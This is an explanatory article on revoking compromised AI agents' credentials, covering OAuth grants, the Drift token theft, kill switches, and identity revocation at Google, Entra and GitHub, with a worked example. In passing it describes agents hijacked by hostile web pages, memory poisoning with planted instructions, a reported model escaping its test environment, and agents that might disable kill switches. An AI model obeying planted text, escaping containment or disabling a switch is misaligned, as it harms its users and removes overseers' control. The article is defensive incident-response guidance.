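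Material, which sells protection for mailboxes and connected applications, reports in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that 45% of organizations do nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale and another 33% monitor them manually, for example in spreadsheets. Both companies sell a remedy for the problem they measured, and their samples may not resemble other organizations. The figures suggest that forgotten access is common, but they are less reliable as estimates of how common it is.

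Retiring an agent properly takes more than revoking its tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems, which someone could later use to bring it back. It recommends removing the agent from every access list and transferring whatever it owns. It also describes permanently erasing a rogue agent's existence, which goes too far if it includes the logs. The company can delete the agent's permissions and still keep its logs, which Surapani and colleagues want to preserve because investigators will need them.

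The Sprinto author suggests that this record include when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, the agent or someone with its credentials is still active. Comparing the two times takes little effort and catches many incomplete revocations, but it will miss an agent that acts under its user's identity, because the service logs those actions as the user's.

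Removing an agent can also do harm. The same article describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer record up to date, while another system reads that record every Monday to prepare renewal quotes. After the agent is removed, the quotes go out with old data and nobody notices at first. This risk is a good reason to find out what an agent does before retiring it, but it doesn't do much to justify keeping a compromised agent running.

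### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In 2025, attackers stole refresh tokens that belonged to Drift, a chat and sales tool owned by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The attackers used the tokens to enter the Salesforce environments of more than 700 organizations, including Cloudflare and PagerDuty, according to Material's article. Material thinks the tokens probably came from earlier phishing, but offers no evidence.

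With these tokens, the attackers did not have to log in, so a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, could not stop them. No AI agent was involved, but Drift's access could be revoked like an agent's delegated grant. Each customer could withdraw it without changing an employee's password or disconnecting any other application. Under the revocation standard, Salesloft could also ask for every token issued to Drift to be revoked, which is much quicker than waiting for 700 customers to act.

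But the attackers had already exported data from Salesforce and searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. A customer might have pasted an AWS key into a support request months earlier. That key doesn't depend on Drift's grant, so it keeps working after Drift loses access, and the company has to replace it at AWS. To find every such key, the company has to search the same records the attackers took, preferably before the attackers find the keys themselves.

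Material sells software that monitors what connected applications do. It argues that companies should use such monitoring instead of relying on a check when they first connect an application, which would have found nothing wrong with Drift. Material is right about the check, because Drift was a legitimate product that its customers had chosen. Monitoring could also have cut the theft short, but only a narrower grant or cleaner records could have reduced what each token could read.

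### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation stops future calls, but as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes, it cannot recall information a recipient has already received. Revocation could not recover the Drift customers' data.

Changes the agent has made also remain in place. It may have confirmed an order, edited a price, or set up a rule that forwards the owner's mail to an outside address. A forwarding rule is especially easy to miss, because the mail service applies it without any token from the agent. The owner has to review the agent's actions one by one and reverse those she can. She needs the logs to do this, which is another reason not to delete the agent's record in a hurry.

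Surapani and colleagues include memory poisoning among the reasons for revoking an agent. In this attack, someone plants false or hostile text in the notes the agent keeps between tasks. If the owner later reactivates the agent with new tokens but the old notes, it may follow the planted instructions again.

### Kill switches

In 2026, companies and legislators proposed kill switches, which stop an AI system with one command. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, announced one in November. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the switch can end an agent's process, prevent the agent from restarting, and cut its access to a company's network.

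This covers the fifth of the six steps well, and the network block keeps the agent from reaching internal systems with credentials that are still valid. But none of the three functions withdraws a grant at an outside service, so a thief who has copied the agent's token to another computer can keep using it, and a sub-agent running at another company can keep operating.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that a kill switch "doesn't tell you when to press it." He thinks the hard part is working out in time which agent to stop. Mitiga competes in the same market, but the incidents support his view. Nobody could have used a kill switch in time to stop the deletion at PocketOS. Kill switches are more useful against slower harm, such as an agent paying out refunds all night.

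The proposed laws concern much larger systems than one café's agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of its test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button".

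Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent monitoring company Evoke Security, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. That is a fair objection to a single switch for all AI, but a weaker one to the House bill, which IT Brew describes as requiring each developer only to be able to halt its own systems. With either approach, halting a widely used model could interrupt critical services that depend on it, and it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should make that decision. An agent that can escape its limits might also disable the switch, so the switch has to be out of the agent's reach.

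Halting the model to stop one agent would also stop every other agent that uses that model, and the compromised agent's tokens would still be valid. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, told IT Brew that companies should inventory their agents and give each one an identity whose access they can revoke. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular also recommends credentials with a time limit. Unlike an off switch, these stop working even if nobody notices a problem. The limit has to apply to the refresh token too.

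## Revoking a user's whole identity

An agent with identity-level access has no grant of its own to revoke, so shutting it out means revoking its user's access. The revocation has to cover every account, session, key, device and app grant through which the user can act online.

Suppose an employee lets an agent use the browser where she is logged in to her company's systems, and a hostile web page hijacks it. To shut the agent out, somebody has to deal with:

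- her password, and her passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a phone or computer stores in place of a password;
- open sessions in browsers and applications, which continue without the password;
- devices that stay signed in or can approve a new login;
- personal keys, such as tokens she created for her own scripts;
- grants she has given to other applications;
- recovery addresses, since one that the agent added could let an attacker reset her new password;
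- accounts that don't use her company's central sign-in.

Three emergency measures each cover part of this list. A password reset replaces the password, a forced sign-out ends open sessions, and a suspension blocks the account but keeps its data. The table shows what they do at Google, GitHub, and Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage their employees' logins. For GitHub, the middle row shows the nearest measure to a forced sign-out that it offers companies, which is revoking a user's keys and tokens.

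| Measure | What it ends | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Google: password change | The old password, and grants that include mail | Calendar-only grants, some scripts, the Android phone used for the change |
| Google: forced sign-out | Sign-ins in browsers and on mobile devices | Apps such as Gmail and Drive for desktop, and outside applications |
| Google: suspension | Sign-in, browser sessions, new mail and invitations | Other people's access to files the user has shared |
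| Entra: password reset | The old password | Applications' own sessions |
| Entra: forced sign-out | Refresh tokens and browser cookies, after a few minutes | Access tokens for up to an hour by default, and applications' own sessions |
| Entra: disabling the account | The ability to get new tokens for any connected application | The same, plus data stored on offline devices |
| GitHub: password change | The old password | Personal tokens, SSH keys (which developers use to log in without a password), app grants |
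| GitHub: revoking a user's credentials | Her keys' and tokens' access to the company's protected resources | Keys that belong to a repository, and applications' own tokens |
| GitHub: suspension | Access to the company's resources | Nothing at first, but the old keys can return with the account |

### Whether app grants survive a password reset

Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* says that a new password revokes both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of applications that can read the user's mail. Google announced this rule in 2016. Security companies often claim that OAuth grants survive a password change. Material's article in The Hacker News says grants "don't reset when passwords change", and its article in Help Net Security says stolen tokens "survive password resets". These claims are wrong for Google grants that include mail. The Help Net Security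 article is largely about attackers who use stolen tokens to get into Gmail, which the rule covers.

A password reset can cut off a broad grant and spare a narrow one. According to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page from Nylas, which connects applications to mail and calendars, Google leaves a refresh token valid after a password change if the token covers only the calendar. This is convenient if an employee's scheduling agent is working properly, but if the agent has been leaking her appointments, changing her password won't stop it.

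Google also exempts programs built with Apps Script, its tool for automating its own products, even if they read mail. Some mail programs can stay connected until their access token expires, usually within an hour. If the user changes her password on an Android phone, that phone's sync token survives, so she shouldn't make the change on a phone the agent can control.

Google contradicts itself on app passwords, which are separate passwords for older programs that don't support OAuth. It says on one page that a password change has no effect on them, and elsewhere that a reset revokes them all. Deleting them by hand revokes them either way.

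Changing a GitHub password does not appear to revoke the account's tokens. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists the reasons a token can stop working, including a year without use and accidental publication, but does not list a password change. GitHub treats dealing with tokens and SSH keys as a separate task from resetting the password. Even signing the user out of GitHub's own mobile app requires a separate revocation.

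In an emergency, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user's account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. The procedure doesn't rely on a new password if the account exists only in Entra. If the company also keeps the account on its own servers, administrators should reset the password there twice, to guard against an attacker who logs in with a stolen password hash.

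Material's claim is too broad as a statement about OAuth, but it is a sensible assumption in an emergency. The user can check it against her list of connected applications and remove any she doesn't recognize or no longer trusts.

### Sessions that continue after a forced sign-out

A forced sign-out at one service may leave the user logged in at another. If the employee opens her company's expense system through Entra, her browser receives two session cookies, one from each. Microsoft says Entra cannot directly end the expense system's session, and the expense system might not send her browser back to Entra until that session ends. A hijacked agent in her browser could keep approving expenses after the administrator has signed her out.

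Access also continues when the user changes her password at the connected service instead. CircleCI, which runs automated tests on code, warns that sessions opened through GitHub continue after a user resets her CircleCI password. She has to revoke CircleCI's access in GitHub to end them.

Access tokens cause a shorter delay. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that Microsoft 365 access tokens expire after an hour by default. Administrators can revoke them sooner in applications that support Microsoft's continuous checks, so the guidance is too absolute in saying that they cannot be revoked. For other applications, the administrator should plan for the full hour.

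The order of the steps also matters, because an agent that knows the old password can log straight back in if the administrator signs the employee out before changing it. According to Google's *Manage a user's security settings*, an administrator can do both for a Google account from the same set of controls, and can also remove the user's security keys, which serve as a second login factor.

### Suspensions that bring back old keys

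Suspension is the most thorough of the three measures, but it has to reach every connected service. Microsoft says Entra typically passes account changes on to connected applications every 20 to 40 minutes. GitHub's *Deprovisioning and reinstating users with SCIM* explains that the "Deactivate" button in Okta's login software suspends the user at GitHub, while the "Suspend" button sends GitHub no request. An administrator who clicks "Suspend" because the name seems to fit may leave the employee's GitHub tokens working.

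GitHub's usual form of suspension is reversible. If the company suspends the employee, cleans her laptop and reinstates her, GitHub restores her personal tokens, SSH keys and app authorizations along with her account. An attacker who copied one of those tokens can use it again. The company should delete the old credentials before reinstating her.

Permanent revocation deletes her keys, tokens and app authorizations, but also the repositories she owns. A company can trigger it by accident. When an administrator deletes an Entra user, the deletion can be reversed for 30 days. Entra then makes it permanent, and the revocation on GitHub becomes permanent too.

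Google's suspension has different gaps. K12MT's *Google Admin*, a guide for administrators, notes that other people can still open files a suspended user has shared. If the hijacked agent shared a folder with the attacker's address, the attacker can still open it after the employee is suspended. Suspension also blocks new mail, so neither the attacker nor the employee can receive password resets at that account. Administrators remove outside applications' access in a separate step after a forced sign-out, so they should also check that access after a suspension.

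### Keys that belong to something else

Some credentials that an agent creates under its user's name don't belong to her account. GitHub's deploy keys, which give a program access to one repository, belong to that repository. GitHub lets a company delete all the keys and tokens of a managed user, whose account the company controls. This also removes any deploy key created with one of her deleted personal tokens, but not those created through GitHub's website, as a browser agent would create them.

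The access tokens that GitHub issues to an installed application also survive, as do the tokens of automated jobs already running. According to GitHub, any SSH keys created with a fine-grained token also keep working after a company withdraws that token's access. These are good reasons to search the logs for new credentials instead of relying on the deletion command.

The command works through accounts in batches, so it may also delete a replacement key that the employee creates while it is still running. She has to wait for it to finish before she rebuilds anything.

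In June 2026, GitHub introduced a way to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. In August, it announced that a company can instead revoke only certain types, such as the user's personal tokens, and leave SSH keys alone (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). This reduces the interruption but still can't single out an agent. If the user's deployment script and agent each use a personal token, revoking that type stops both.

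### A worked example with 40 accounts and five agents

The numbers in this example are assumptions. An employee has 40 accounts, of which 28 use her company's central sign-in and 12 have their own passwords. Ten of the 28 keep sessions of their own that the central system can't end. She has five agents:

- a browser agent, now hijacked, which can use all 40 accounts;
- a mail agent and a scheduling agent, which use grants issued through the central sign-in;
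- a coding agent, which uses her personal token at one of the 12 separate accounts;
- a reporting agent, which has its own account.

The administrator starts by disabling the employee's central account and ending its sessions. Access to 18 accounts stops within an hour. The browser agent can still use up to 22 others, 10 with their own sessions and 12 with their own passwords. The employee can't work in the systems that need her central login, and her mail and scheduling agents stop although nothing is wrong with them. The coding agent keeps working, which helps unless the attacker has copied its token.

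To finish the revocation, someone has to go into each of the remaining 22 accounts, end its sessions, delete her keys, and change the password if there is one. This also stops the coding agent. Only the reporting agent keeps working throughout.

| | After disabling the central account | After clearing the other accounts too |
|---|---|---|
| Places where somebody has acted | 1 | 1 + 10 + 12 = 23 |
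| Accounts the hijacked agent may still use | Up to 22 | None, if the list was complete |
| Healthy agents stopped | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

If each place takes ten minutes, one person would need 230 minutes to clear all 23. An agent that acts once a second could take up to 13,800 actions in the last account before it loses access. The person should begin with the accounts where a single action could do the most harm, such as the bank or the company's web hosting. If the browser agent runs on the employee's own computer, disconnecting that computer first would stop the agent itself and leave only copied credentials as a risk.

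The employee then has to get one new central login, sign in again on, say, three devices, replace six personal keys (including the coding agent's), and grant access again to her mail and scheduling agents. These are 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 12 tasks, or another two hours at ten minutes each. The estimate is optimistic for keys, because she has to find every script that used the old ones. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns users that their automations will break and that they cannot restore the deleted credentials.

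Revoking a user's whole identity is a disruptive response to one bad agent, but it can be the right choice because it doesn't require anyone to know which credential the agent used. GitHub advises companies to treat a threat as real if they can't quickly rule it out, and to scale back the response as evidence comes in. It also warns against taking every available measure for every incident. Disabling the central account of the employee with the browser agent at once is reasonable, because she would lose only a few hours to a false alarm, while a real attack could do the company much more harm. Cutting off all her colleagues would be much harder to justify, since revoking every member's credentials could, according to GitHub, take months of work to put right.

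### With and without an administrator

The hijacked agent can't use the employee's permissions to undo the suspension, because her administrator works from a different account. If the agent had been using the administrator's login, the company would need a second administrator whose account the agent had never accessed.

The administrator can revoke access only within the company's systems, though. Many developers use a personal GitHub account for work. According to GitHub's *How should I offboard users?*, removing such a user from the company's account ends her access to its private code, but she can still sign in and use everything else she has on GitHub. The agent in her browser can do the same. Similarly, Microsoft says Entra's forced sign-out doesn't cover outside users, because they sign in through their own organization. For these accounts, and for the 12 with their own passwords,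 the administrator needs the employee's help.

A private person has to do all of this herself, while an agent or attacker has the same control over her accounts as she does. Entra's sign-out command doesn't support personal Microsoft accounts, and at GitHub only members of companies with managed accounts can delete all their keys and tokens in one step. If she had 40 unconnected accounts and each took ten minutes, she would need almost seven hours.

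A sensible order for her would be:

1. Stop the agent, and work from a device it has never used.
2. Secure the mailbox that receives her password resets, starting with its recovery addresses.
3. Change the mailbox password, then sign out everywhere and remove unfamiliar passkeys, devices, forwarding rules and app grants.
4. Do the same for her password manager, if the agent could open it.
5. Work through the other accounts, starting with those that hold money or can't recover deleted data.

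Recovery addresses come early in the process because an attacker who controls one can use it to reset the new password. On GitHub, only the primary address and a backup address can receive a reset link. But GitHub treats every verified address as a backup unless the user has chosen a specific one, so an attacker may need to add only one address to receive the link. A second login factor would still block the reset if the attacker couldn't supply it.

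Beyond securing the login, GitHub's *Preventing unauthorized access* tells users to check for new deploy keys, unfamiliar collaborators, and private repositories that have become public. It also tells them to check webhooks, which automatically notify another server when something changes, because an attacker can use one to intercept new code. None of these depend on the user's password, so someone who only changes it may feel safe while the attacker continues to receive new code.

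GitHub asks for the password again before sensitive actions such as adding an SSH key or authorizing an application. This can stop a browser agent that has only an open session, but not one whose browser fills in the saved password.

### Whose actions were they?

After the agent loses its access, the company still has to repair the damage. Suppose 200 changes were made to its supplier list under an employee's name on the day of the attack. She made 150 of them and the agent made the other 50, some of which may be false bank details. If the service's log records only her name, the company can't tell which 50 to reverse, and restoring the previous day's list would also erase her 150 good changes.

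Other evidence may help separate the agent's changes from the user's. Changes made at three in the morning, or ten changes in one second, probably came from the agent. The agent's application may have kept its own record of tool calls, which is useful if the agent could not alter it. A network address can distinguish the agent from the user if the agent ran on a remote server, but not if it ran in a browser on the user's laptop.

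Much of this evidence will be missing unless the company arranged to record it before the incident. GitHub notes that what investigators can see depends on the company's plan and on settings, such as the disclosure of network addresses, that need to be switched on in advance. Investigators should also copy the logs before they clean up. The employee can go through the changes from memory, but she is unlikely to remember 150 edits accurately, and the agent may have made edits that she could mistake for her own.

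The agent's actions are much easier to identify if it has a separate token, even one that carries the user's name. GitHub lets companies find the log entries produced by a particular access token. If only the agent used its token, those entries are a list of what to check. The author's name on a piece of code is weaker evidence because GitHub attributes saved changes by email address. If the employee gets a new account with the same address, GitHub assigns her old changes to that account, along with any the agent made with her address.

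The gap in the log can also harm the user. If the agent approved a payment in her name, she may not be able to show that she didn't approve it herself. A dishonest employee could also blame an agent for a payment she approved herself. The company can't settle either case from a log that records only the user's name, which is a strong reason to give agents their own identities even when their permissions are broad.

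### What nobody can reissue

Most credentials can be replaced, even if the process is tedious, but the information an agent has read may not be replaceable. The employee can't change her date of birth, and services that accept it as proof of identity will keep accepting it from a thief. She can get a new passport with a new number, but a company that checks only a picture of a passport may still accept a scan of the old one, which shows her face, name and birthplace.

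She can't withdraw her past correspondence either. Years of mail may reveal her illnesses, her salary and the names of her children, and give an attacker enough detail to write convincing messages to people she knows, even without access to her account. She can warn her contacts and ask banks or other services not to rely on the stolen details, but this makes misuse harder without preventing it.

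Deleting her accounts wouldn't help. The copies would remain, and any leaked keys would still work, as Vercel warned its customers. Data can also stay on her own devices, because Microsoft says a company can wipe a device only when it's online.

### The two revocations compared

The last table returns to the employee with 40 accounts and compares her browser agent with one that has separate grants at three services. As before, each place takes ten minutes to deal with. The shorter response, for the three grants, is enough only if the agent had no access beyond them. If it could also read her password store or use her browser, she needs the same response as for the browser agent, even though the agent was registered under its own name at every service.

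| | Revoking one agent with three grants | Revoking the user's whole identity |
|---|---|---|
| Places to act | 3 | 23 |
| Time to cut access | 30 minutes | 230 minutes |
| Work interrupted | The agent's tasks and those of sub-agents that depend on it | The employee's own work and three healthy agents |
| Work to rebuild | Up to three new grants, if she still wants the agent | 12 tasks, about two hours |
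| Access that may survive | Unexpired access tokens, and credentials the agent created | Applications' own sessions, deploy keys, shared folders and forgotten accounts |
| Finding what to reverse | Search the logs for the agent's name or token | Separate the agent's actions from the user's by time, speed and memory |
| Harm that remains | Data already copied, and actions that services have completed | The same, but potentially from all 40 accounts |
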